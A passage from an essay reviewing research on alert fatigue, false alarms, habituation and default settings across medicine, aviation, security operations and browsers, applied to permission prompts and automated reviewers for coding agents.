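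Tang and colleagues had no independent check on whether the flagged prescriptions were wrong, and they didn't measure what happened to patients. Their figures show how effectively each level stopped prescriptions, not how much harm it prevented, so a mandatory block on a correct prescription would also count as a success.

### Pilots and collision commands

Pilots have far less room for their own judgement when they receive a command to avoid a collision. Airliners carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. If a collision looks possible, TCAS first announces the traffic so the pilots can look for it. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command such as "climb, climb", about 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet. When both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one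 climbs and the other descends. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots must obey immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise.

On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller instructed the Russian crew to descend just as they received a command to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. They followed the controller. The DHL crew followed their own TCAS command to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes.

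TCAS's designers assumed that a pilot who receives a climb command starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. Researchers used a radar near Boston to compare this assumption with pilots' behaviour between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13% of responses to climb commands matched the assumption. In 63% of cases, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

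Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb. Controllers around Boston often let pilots keep their distance by eye in good weather, and TCAS has no information about that arrangement. Ignoring the command may be sensible in such a case, but it undermines the coordination between the two aircraft. In the same researchers' simulations of European airspace, TCAS cut the risk of a near collision about 50-fold when both pilots obeyed, but only about fourfold when one didn't respond.

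Newer European data are no more reassuring at first sight. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace. In this study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, pilots' responses to 1,032 initial commands from the collision-avoidance system could be assessed. Eight seconds after the command, pilots had followed it correctly in 38% of cases. The response was too weak in 24% and too strong in 5%, and in 34% the aircraft was moving the wrong way.

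Eight seconds is a strict limit, though. When an aircraft in level flight receives a descend command, the pilot is allowed five seconds to react, and the aircraft then needs about 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach the required rate. A pilot who responded as the designers expected would therefore take about 8.1 seconds and just miss the limit. The radar also updated only every four seconds, so the researchers couldn't tell exactly when each command began.

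Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots had followed 55% by the 12-second mark. Most of the improvement came from commands to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. The share of these commands followed by movement in the wrong direction fell from 42% at eight seconds to 19% at 12. The commands measured at the two times were not identical, but the drop suggests that many pilots were responding slowly rather than disobeying. Many may also have intended to level off anyway, in which case the command would have been a nuisance alert to them.

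Extra time did not help with climb commands. Pilots correctly followed only 22% of them at eight seconds and 21% at 12 seconds. Seeing the other aircraft does not easily explain this. Pilots are less likely to spot it at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster, yet they correctly followed only four of 28 climb commands above 29,000 feet.

Pilots themselves report far better compliance. EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots, who reported that they hadn't followed 15% of commands and had responded in the opposite direction to 6%. The most common reason for not following a command, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* explains that participation was voluntary and that the questions covered the five years to 2017. Pilots may have forgotten weak responses. They also may not have realized at the time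 that a response was too weak, because a pilot who starts to climb gently after six seconds probably believes that they followed the command.

Repeated exposure can't easily explain the radar results, because pilots so rarely receive these commands. Michalski and Drozdowski's data contain 1,256 initial commands in more than nine million flight hours, or roughly one for every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 900 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. Lack of practice seems a more likely explanation, and Eurocontrol recommends regular simulator sessions in which pilots don't know that a command is coming.

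### Alarms in security operations centres

Security analysts, by contrast, receive alarms all day. They work in security operations centres, where software monitors an organisation's computers and networks for signs of an attack. Analysts triage the alarms, deciding which to investigate and closing the rest.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviews with 21 about the quality of their alarms. Survey respondents said their tools produce many false alarms, which people have to check by hand. The study recorded analysts' perceptions, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. Other alarms are nuisance alerts, which are accurate but don't need investigating. For example, a tool may detect a server sending out a huge amount of data at 3 a.m., which an analyst recognises as the nightly backup.

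Kokulu and colleagues argued in 2019 that false positives don't significantly affect how security operations centres (SOCs) operate, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026). In the 2026 study, twelve employees of one centre judged whether alarms from their own workplace pointed to genuine security problems, and explained each decision. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification.

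An analyst who can't justify a correct answer may be drawing on experience that is hard to put into words, or may be guessing that the alarm is false because they have learned that most are. If 99 in 100 alarms were false, an analyst who closed every one without reading it would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety unless researchers also report how many of the real attacks the analysts caught. The study also had only 12 participants, who knew that researchers were watching, so it is weak evidence of how analysts treat alarms at the end of a normal shift.

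### Why an override rate doesn't measure alert fatigue

An override rate can be high whether or not doctors have alert fatigue, though researchers often treat a high rate as a sign of it. Suppose that doctors on a ward receive 100 alerts a week, of which 10 matter. At first they read each one, override the 90 that don't matter and act on the 10 that do. A year later they have stopped reading them and act on 10 more or less at random, so they catch only one of the important ones. The override rate was 90% throughout, although the alerts had lost most of their value.

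Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a better measure of alert fatigue. Only one review offered an explicit measure, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Doctors may also act on an alert they override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert and then order a heart tracing or stop one of the drugs. The hospital's records still count this as an override. That may help explain why 88.4% of the prescribers who answered the study's survey rated the system as at least moderately useful, despite overriding most of its alerts.

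Comparing override rates for different kinds of alert gives a better clue to whether doctors still judge them. Ray and colleagues argue that if doctors override every kind at a similarly high rate, they have probably stopped telling them apart, but if the rates differ, they are still making judgements, even if some are bad. Nanji and colleagues found rates ranging from 24% for interactions between a drug and a class of drugs to 85% for preferred-drug lists, which suggests doctors were still telling alerts apart. In a hospital like that, making the severity of interaction alerts clearer might help more than showing fewer of them.

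The overrides at the Alabama hospital look more like fatigue. Prescribers there overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. The rate also barely differed between patients who had received the drug before (98.9%) and those with no record of receiving it (98.8%). In informal conversations, doctors told Masud and colleagues that prescribers often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. Still, most of the alerts in every group concerned a drug other than the listed allergen, so prescribers might have overridden nearly all of them even if they had read each one.

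A single year's data can't show whether people have alert fatigue, because fatigue is a decline over time. Ray and colleagues propose measuring it as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences such as workload. They stress that nobody has yet tested this measure. It would at least distinguish fatigue from alerts that were poor from the start, and it would avoid treating every increase in overrides as fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes two medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Doctors may have become less attentive over those years, or the systems may have produced more alerts that deserved an override.

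The proposal would take a lot of work. Experts would have to judge a sample of responses soon after a system's introduction and again months later, using the same criteria. Reviewers in different studies have disagreed widely about what counts as appropriate. Newton and colleagues (2026) recommend also asking clinicians about their experience of fatigue. The answers could help explain a decline, though people who have stopped noticing alerts may not know how many they miss.

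Permission prompts would need the same kind of study, because users' approval rate could stay constant even if they stopped reading the prompts. Researchers would have to compare how often new and experienced users reject commands they should reject.

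## Why do people stop responding to alerts, and when are they right to?

A doctor who overrides almost every allergy alert may have noticed that almost all of them are unnecessary. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare, and people who work with one soon learn this. Some then stop responding to the real alerts too. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much time and effort checking takes, what harm it prevents, and sometimes who would suffer that harm.

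### How many alerts are real?

Three quantities determine the share of alerts that are real. Let *p* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate (the share of hazardous cases that set off an alert) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that set one off). Out of *N* cases, *pN* are hazardous and *phN* of those produce an alert. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, but (1 − *p*)*fN* of those produce one too. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives:

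share of alerts that are real = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a detector screens an agent's commands, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous (*p* = 0.001). The detector flags 90% of dangerous commands (*h* = 0.9) and 5% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.05). Out of 100,000 commands, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, or about 1.8%, are real.

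Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more of the dangerous commands does. Lowering the false-alarm rate *f* from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts false alarms from about 5,000 to 500 and raises that share from 1.8% to about 15%. Raising the hit rate to 100% while leaving *f* at 0.05 would increase it only to 2.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless command in 1,000.

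A prompt before every action is a detector with *h* = *f* = 1, because it flags every command, dangerous or harmless. The formula then reduces to *p*, so only 0.1% of prompts concern a dangerous command. An alert from the first detector multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by *h*/*f*, or 18, but a prompt leaves them unchanged. Claude Code's list of exempt commands helps a little by letting some harmless commands run without a prompt.

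The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern explosives detectors for cabin baggage have hit rates of 75–90% and false-alarm rates of 6–20%. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, only about one in 67,000 alarms would be correct, even with the best of those rates. In the paper's experiment with airport screeners, 12% of the X-ray images contained a bomb and 60% of the detector's alarms were correct. Laboratory studies generally need hazards to be this common because participants would otherwise hardly ever see one. They may therefore understate how often people ignore alarms at work.

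Over 11 months, an air traffic control system in West Africa produced 315 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Experts classified 313 of them as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of such alerts, and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low, were nuisance alerts in American centres that handle aircraft between airports. The estimates were based partly on how often controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance, which would inflate the nuisance rate and hide the controller's mistake.

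Rare hazards have the opposite effect on silence, making it more reliable. In the first example, the detector stays silent for 94,915 commands, of which only 10 are dangerous. A developer who relied on its silence would be right 99.99% of the time, so the habit would rarely feel like a mistake.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms often respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two experiments from 1995 that measured it. In one, by Getty and colleagues, participants responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real but slowed down when only 25% were. In the other, by Bliss and colleagues, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were real. Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that were real, a habit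 called probability matching, while about 10% responded to every alarm or to none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are real and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The strategy is worse when a missed hazard does serious harm, because someone who responds to a random quarter of their alarms will catch only a quarter of the real ones.

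A better rule is to respond whenever the harm a response would prevent if the alert is real, multiplied by the chance that it is real, outweighs the burden of responding. When 1.8% of alerts are real, that harm must be at least 56 times as great as the burden. A fire or a deleted database easily meets that threshold, at least if responding takes only a few seconds.

People respond to alarms much better when they can check them, and checking often takes little effort. In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, a total of 256 participants did a quality-control job with an alarm while working on other tasks. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check an alarm, and half or fewer of the alarms were real, most of them ignored a substantial number. Giving participants access to the underlying data dramatically reduced this cry-wolf effect,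 even though looking at the data took time away from another task. The improvement depended on how much else participants had to do, but not on how much effort a check took.

This is somewhat encouraging for permission prompts, because users can check the command they display. But even the least reliable alarm in these experiments was real 10% of the time, about 100 times as often as a prompt in the example above. The participants also had a clear standard for judging whether an alarm was correct, while a developer may not be able to tell what a long command would do.

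### Are false alarms worse than misses?

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge went outside its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, a second had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials. One of these alarms gave only false alarms, and the other made only misses.

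False alarms did more harm than missed failures. Participants whose alarm gave false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm missed failures and 0.82 seconds for those with no alarm. They were also the worst at telling failures from normal readings. They would have done better on both measures without the alarm. But they still responded to 93% of the correct alarms, so the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay while they double-checked the gauge.

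False alarms seem to have made people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence, although in theory they should affect only compliance, meaning whether people respond when an alarm sounds. The false-alarm group's alarm never missed a failure, so they could have safely ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet their joystick control was worse than that of people with no alarm, even in the seconds before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses, by contrast, reduced reliance but not compliance.

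Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is conspicuous, whereas people may not notice a miss until later, if at all, so false alarms may make people think the whole system is unreliable. The frequent noise may also have been distracting. With about eight people in each group, the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that designers should accept more misses in real systems, because a missed failure in this experiment harmed nobody.

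### Professionals who kept responding

A high rate of false alarms doesn't always make people miss real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data surrounding 495 conflict alerts in the United States. Overall, 45% were false, with the rate ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers there responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on nearly the same data from five centres, adds that aircraft came too close no more often where there were more false alerts.

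Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert appeared. Watching the radar is their main job, so the alert was a second check. They relied on it more when a conflict was hard to picture from the display. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that people cope well with false alarms when they have other information. But about half of these alerts were real, so the result doesn't show how controllers would treat a system like the West African one.

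Security analysts in one experiment also coped better than the cry-wolf effect would predict. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had two groups judge simulated alarms about attacks on a computer network. False alarms made up 50% of the total for one group and 86% for the other. The second group worked more slowly, and a larger share of the alarms they classified as attacks were false, but they weren't significantly worse at spotting real attacks. That larger share may mostly reflect the number of false alarms they saw, since someone who misjudges the same proportion of false alarms in both conditions will wrongly report more attacks when more of the alarms are false.

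The participants in that experiment had no task other than judging alarms. The evidence over longer periods is less encouraging, at least for the general public. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites research showing that public warnings about a hazard become less effective at prompting people to prepare when many of them are false alarms.

### Habituation

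People may ignore an alarm because they have learned to distrust it, but they can also become habituated to it without drawing any conclusion about it. People respond less and less to almost anything they see or hear repeatedly, and this can happen even if every alert is correct.

People may start paying less attention to a warning as early as the second time they see it. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling as it was repeated. This suggests that people were looking at the warnings less closely, but it doesn't prove that they would have ignored them, since familiar things take less effort to recognise.

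Certificate warnings illustrate how habituation and distrust combine. A browser displays one when it cannot confirm a website's identity, usually because the site's owner has made a mistake or let a certificate expire. In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and found that a majority ignored these warnings in a wide variety of conditions. They concluded that repeatedly seeing the warnings when there is no real threat effectively trains people to ignore them.

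Even so, people don't ignore all browser warnings equally. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used telemetry from Chrome and Firefox to study more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware or phishing (fake websites used to steal passwords). They clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 33% of Firefox's. People who had stopped noticing warnings would probably have clicked through all of them at similar rates. The difference between browsers suggests that design also has a large effect, although the browsers may attract different users.

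### Why people miss rare dangers even when they look

A person who reads every alert can still miss the rare one that is real. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target object in a cluttered picture, somewhat as a baggage screener does. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did, even though the rarer targets were no harder to see.

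One explanation is that people get used to answering "no" and press the key too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this by asking 20 adults to search pictures for tools. Half of them could press another key to correct their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools that each group missed.

| How often a tool appeared | No chance to correct | Could correct |
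|---|---|---|
| 50% of pictures | 10% | 4% |
| 10% of pictures | 19% | 10% |
| 2% of pictures | 31% | 10% |

Participants had often seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. On this evidence, an undo button would prevent many of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would cause the same problem in radiology, where doctors typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited an earlier study that found no significant effect there.

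Later research suggests they were too optimistic. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the test. The radiologists may also have been more careful in the test because they knew they were being tested. But they weren't hitting a key every couple of seconds, so hasty key presses can't easily explain the difference.

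A more recent explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 pictures. The T appeared in 10% of the pictures for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the pictures, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. The researchers couldn't assign people to let their minds wander, so the evidence for a causal link is indirect. Earlier eye-tracking studies found that people sometimes look straight at a rare target and still reject it.

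Dangers outside the laboratory can be much rarer than 1%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind those figures, found that each tenfold increase in an item's frequency raised the detection rate by about the same amount.

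The game's figures are for particular kinds of item, so players saw illegal items of some kind far more often than any one rare kind. A developer reading permission prompts also has to look for several kinds of danger, such as a command that deletes files or one that sends a password to a stranger. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and there are ten equally common kinds of danger, each kind appears only once in 10,000 commands. But reading text isn't the same as searching a picture, and a command to delete everything may be easier to recognise than a knife seen edge-on.

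Even trained people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect among American airport screeners and among drivers looking for hazards on the road, and describes it as particularly hard to reduce. Telling people to pay more attention seems unlikely to be enough. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically, but those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

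### When ignoring warnings is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring a warning can be a sensible choice. He was writing about security advice for ordinary computer users, such as to choose strong passwords and inspect web addresses. He argued that users reject this advice because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm it prevents.

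His test compares the effort of following the advice with the harm it prevents. Suppose an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year and each victim loses *H*. Advice that reduces the fraction by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* × *H* a year, so it is worth following only if the effort is less than that. Even perfect advice can't save more than *p* × *H*. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice against it is worth following only if it takes less than about one second a day.

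Herley applied this to phishing, which he estimated 0.37% of users fell for each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. A user who spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. At twice the American minimum wage, that minute a day would cost the country $15.9 billion a year.

Certificate warnings did even worse in Herley's analysis. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates at the time, so they didn't set off the warnings, and almost every certificate error was a false alarm. Herley objected that people who give security advice treat users' time as if it had no value. He agreed that most of the advice has some benefit, and he didn't conclude that browsers could do without certificates.

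The same test works for permission prompts. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, and reading one properly takes five seconds longer than pressing yes. Over 250 working days, reading them all adds about 35 hours. Suppose also that one command in 100,000 is destructive, that each one takes the developer 10 hours to repair, and that a careful reader stops half of them. The developer would see a destructive command about once every four years, so reading every prompt would save an average of 1.25 hours of repairs a year, which doesn't justify the 35 hours spent reading.

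But if one command in 1,000 were destructive, reading would save 125 hours a year, and not reading would be foolish. The table shows how large the loss from a destructive command must be for reading to be worthwhile, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Share of commands that are destructive | Loss at which reading pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 278 hours |

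Developers seldom know which row applies to them. They may have a good idea of how often commands have gone wrong so far, but after a few thousand uneventful approvals they still can't tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. An average loss also combines small losses, such as an afternoon's work, with severe ones, such as a company's data, and some people would pay much more than the average to avoid a severe one.

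Herley's argument has other weaknesses, even for a user who would bear all the harm. Certificate warnings may seem useless partly because they deter attacks, which a count of the attacks they stop would miss. Herley himself noted that attackers avoid certificates so that they don't trigger a warning. If browsers dropped the warnings, or if everyone was known to ignore them, attackers would have less reason to avoid certificates.

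Herley also had no direct evidence that users weigh effort against benefit. He inferred it because they ignore advice that isn't worth following, but habituation would produce the same behaviour. If attacks become common, someone who ignores warnings because the risk is low should start reading them, whereas someone who no longer notices them will carry on as before. Akhawe and Felt's data give Herley some support, because users heeded malware warnings far more often than certificate warnings.

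### When other people bear the harm

Ignoring a warning can be rational for the person who does it but bad for everyone else. Herley observed that American banks refunded nearly all losses from online fraud, and that federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Customers therefore had little financial reason to take precautions, although someone else still bore the loss.

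His case against phishing advice holds despite this objection. He estimated total phishing losses in the United States, whoever bore them, at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per internet user. At the minimum wage, that equals 2.6 minutes of a user's time. Following the advice took longer than that each year, so it would not have been worthwhile even if users had borne the whole loss.

The argument fails when the harm to others is large and the person deciding doesn't count it. A doctor who overrides a correct drug alert saves a few seconds but puts the patient at risk. A pilot who ignores a command to climb also endangers the people on the other aircraft. Neither the patient nor those people have a say in whether checking is worth the trouble.

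Developers can be in the same position. Suppose the destructive command in the earlier example deletes a shared database, so that 1,000 customers lose two hours each and the developer loses 10. Reading the prompts would then take 35 hours a year and save about 250, which is clearly worthwhile overall. But the developer's share of that saving is still only 1.25 hours, so a developer who considers only their own time would keep pressing yes, and would be reasoning correctly.

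Companies can also burden users, which is the "externality" in Herley's title. When a company adds a warning, its users spend nearly all the time needed to read it. Herley estimated that one hour from every American internet user was worth $2.6 billion in total, yet people who wrote security advice rarely weighed users' time against the advice's benefits. A company may benefit from a prompt that nobody reads if it can later blame the user for approving the action. As a result, users see too many prompts and take too little care over each one, though companies and users are both acting rationally.

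### Trust and the wish for control

People also reject automation that has given them few or no false alarms. Trust is one reason, and it seems to depend on whether people trust the machine more than they trust themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people will use an aid only if they believe it performs better than they do, so making it more accurate has no effect until they believe that. In the orange juice plant experiment, people's use of automation also depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own.

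People can misjudge both sides of that comparison. They tend to overestimate their own ability, and they may begin with unrealistic expectations of a machine. In one of the camouflaged-soldier experiments, participants expected an automated detector to make about 14 errors on 200 slides and a previous human participant to make about 46. A detector that made 30 errors would disappoint them, even though it did better than they expected of a human. Nearly a quarter of the participants who chose their own answers over the detector's said they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

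Accurate feedback can correct some of this. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that people were less likely to reject a superior detector if they were shown, after each slide or at the end, how well it had done. But in another experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 67% of students ignored an aid even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Some people prefer to do a task themselves even if a machine would do it equally well. When participants learned that the detector had made about as many errors as they had, 71% justified relying on themselves by saying that they wouldn't earn more by relying on the detector. But that doesn't explain why they preferred to rely on themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that choosing their own answers gave them a feeling of control. The drivers who turned off emergency braking because they wanted full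 control of the car may have felt something similar. Other participants, including 17% of those with an automated aid and 44% of those whose aid was another person, said it was fairer to earn a reward by their own work.

### Workload

Being busy can lead people to rely on automation too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). In a flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants relied too much on an automated monitor only when they also had two other tasks to do by hand. They checked it properly when they had nothing else to do. The monitor saved them work, so they left more to it when they were busier.

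An alert adds work, so someone with too much to do can save time by ignoring it or by acting on it without checking whether it's right. They may choose whichever takes less effort, and the easiest response to a permission prompt is to approve it.

If switching automation on takes several steps, people also tend to keep working the way they started, whether manually or with automation. Dzindolet and colleagues add that high stakes can encourage disuse, because people who care a great deal about a result want to do the work themselves. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The soldiers might have had other reasons, such as systems that didn't work well in the desert.

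### Algorithm aversion

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, sometimes their own. Their pay depended on how accurate the chosen forecasts were. One task was to predict how well business students would do from their applications. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

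*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Permission to make small adjustments was enough, and allowing larger ones made little further difference. People seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. Adjustments can make a good forecast worse, so the benefit comes from persuading people to use the model at all.

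Other researchers have found that people don't dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice on numerical estimates, telling some it came from an algorithm and others it came from a person. People generally gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

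Seeing an error probably explains part of the difference. Participants in the algorithm appreciation studies mostly hadn't watched the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had. In a forecasting experiment, *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did not replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. But after a piece of bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice.

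These experiments are about forecasts, and their results don't apply directly to permission prompts. A developer who is averse to an agent after it makes a mistake will probably read its commands more carefully, which is the opposite of approval fatigue. Aversion is more likely to be a problem for an automated reviewer, such as the model that checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode. The developer immediately sees and has to deal with the error when the reviewer blocks a harmless command, but may never find out when it lets a dangerous one through. A developer could turn off a reviewer that makes fewer mistakes than they would, because they see its false alarms but not their own misses.

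## How much do default settings decide?

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Whoever designs a car, an online account or a coding agent decides whether its safeguards start on or off, and many users never revisit that decision. Turning a safeguard on for everyone can therefore protect far more people than offering it as an option. But a default has less power over people who dislike it. American cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept them from starting unless the driver had pulled out or fastened the seat belt, and a third of drivers in a government survey said somebody had disabled it.

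### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways a default can influence a choice. The simplest is effort, because changing a default takes at least a click and sometimes much more. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

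People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. This depends on trust, and one study found that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person or organisation that set them.

The default can also become a reference point. People treat it as what they already have and judge alternatives by what they would lose by switching, and losses tend to weigh more than gains. In one experiment, arbitrarily labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive.

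Drivers may leave a car's lane-keeping on because they would have to find the setting to switch it off, because they assume the manufacturer had a good reason to turn it on, or because they feel that switching it off means giving up protection.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes a study in which 82% of participants chose to be organ donors when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Compared with having no default, making donation the default barely changed the share who agreed, but making non-donation the default nearly halved it. This suggests that a default matters most when it differs from what people would choose without one.

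### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, more than half of whom came from a single study of German households choosing an electricity tariff. Each study compared an opt-out choice, where people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium-sized. For yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

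Results varied widely. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 studies, made no significant difference in ten, and reduced uptake in two. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Nearly two-thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so the same research team could get very different results with different defaults.

To look for reasons, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design would have triggered the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but the effort of opting out made no detectable difference. This is probably weak evidence about real products, because few of the experiments made opting out difficult. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults may have less effect on people with strong preferences, though they didn't have the data to test this.

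Later criticism concerned nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues averaged 447 results from 212 publications and found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that this average was so high because failed nudges often go unpublished. Their correction reduced it to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the correction reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They considered the evidence for that group inconclusive. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) made a similar correction in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and also got an average close to zero.

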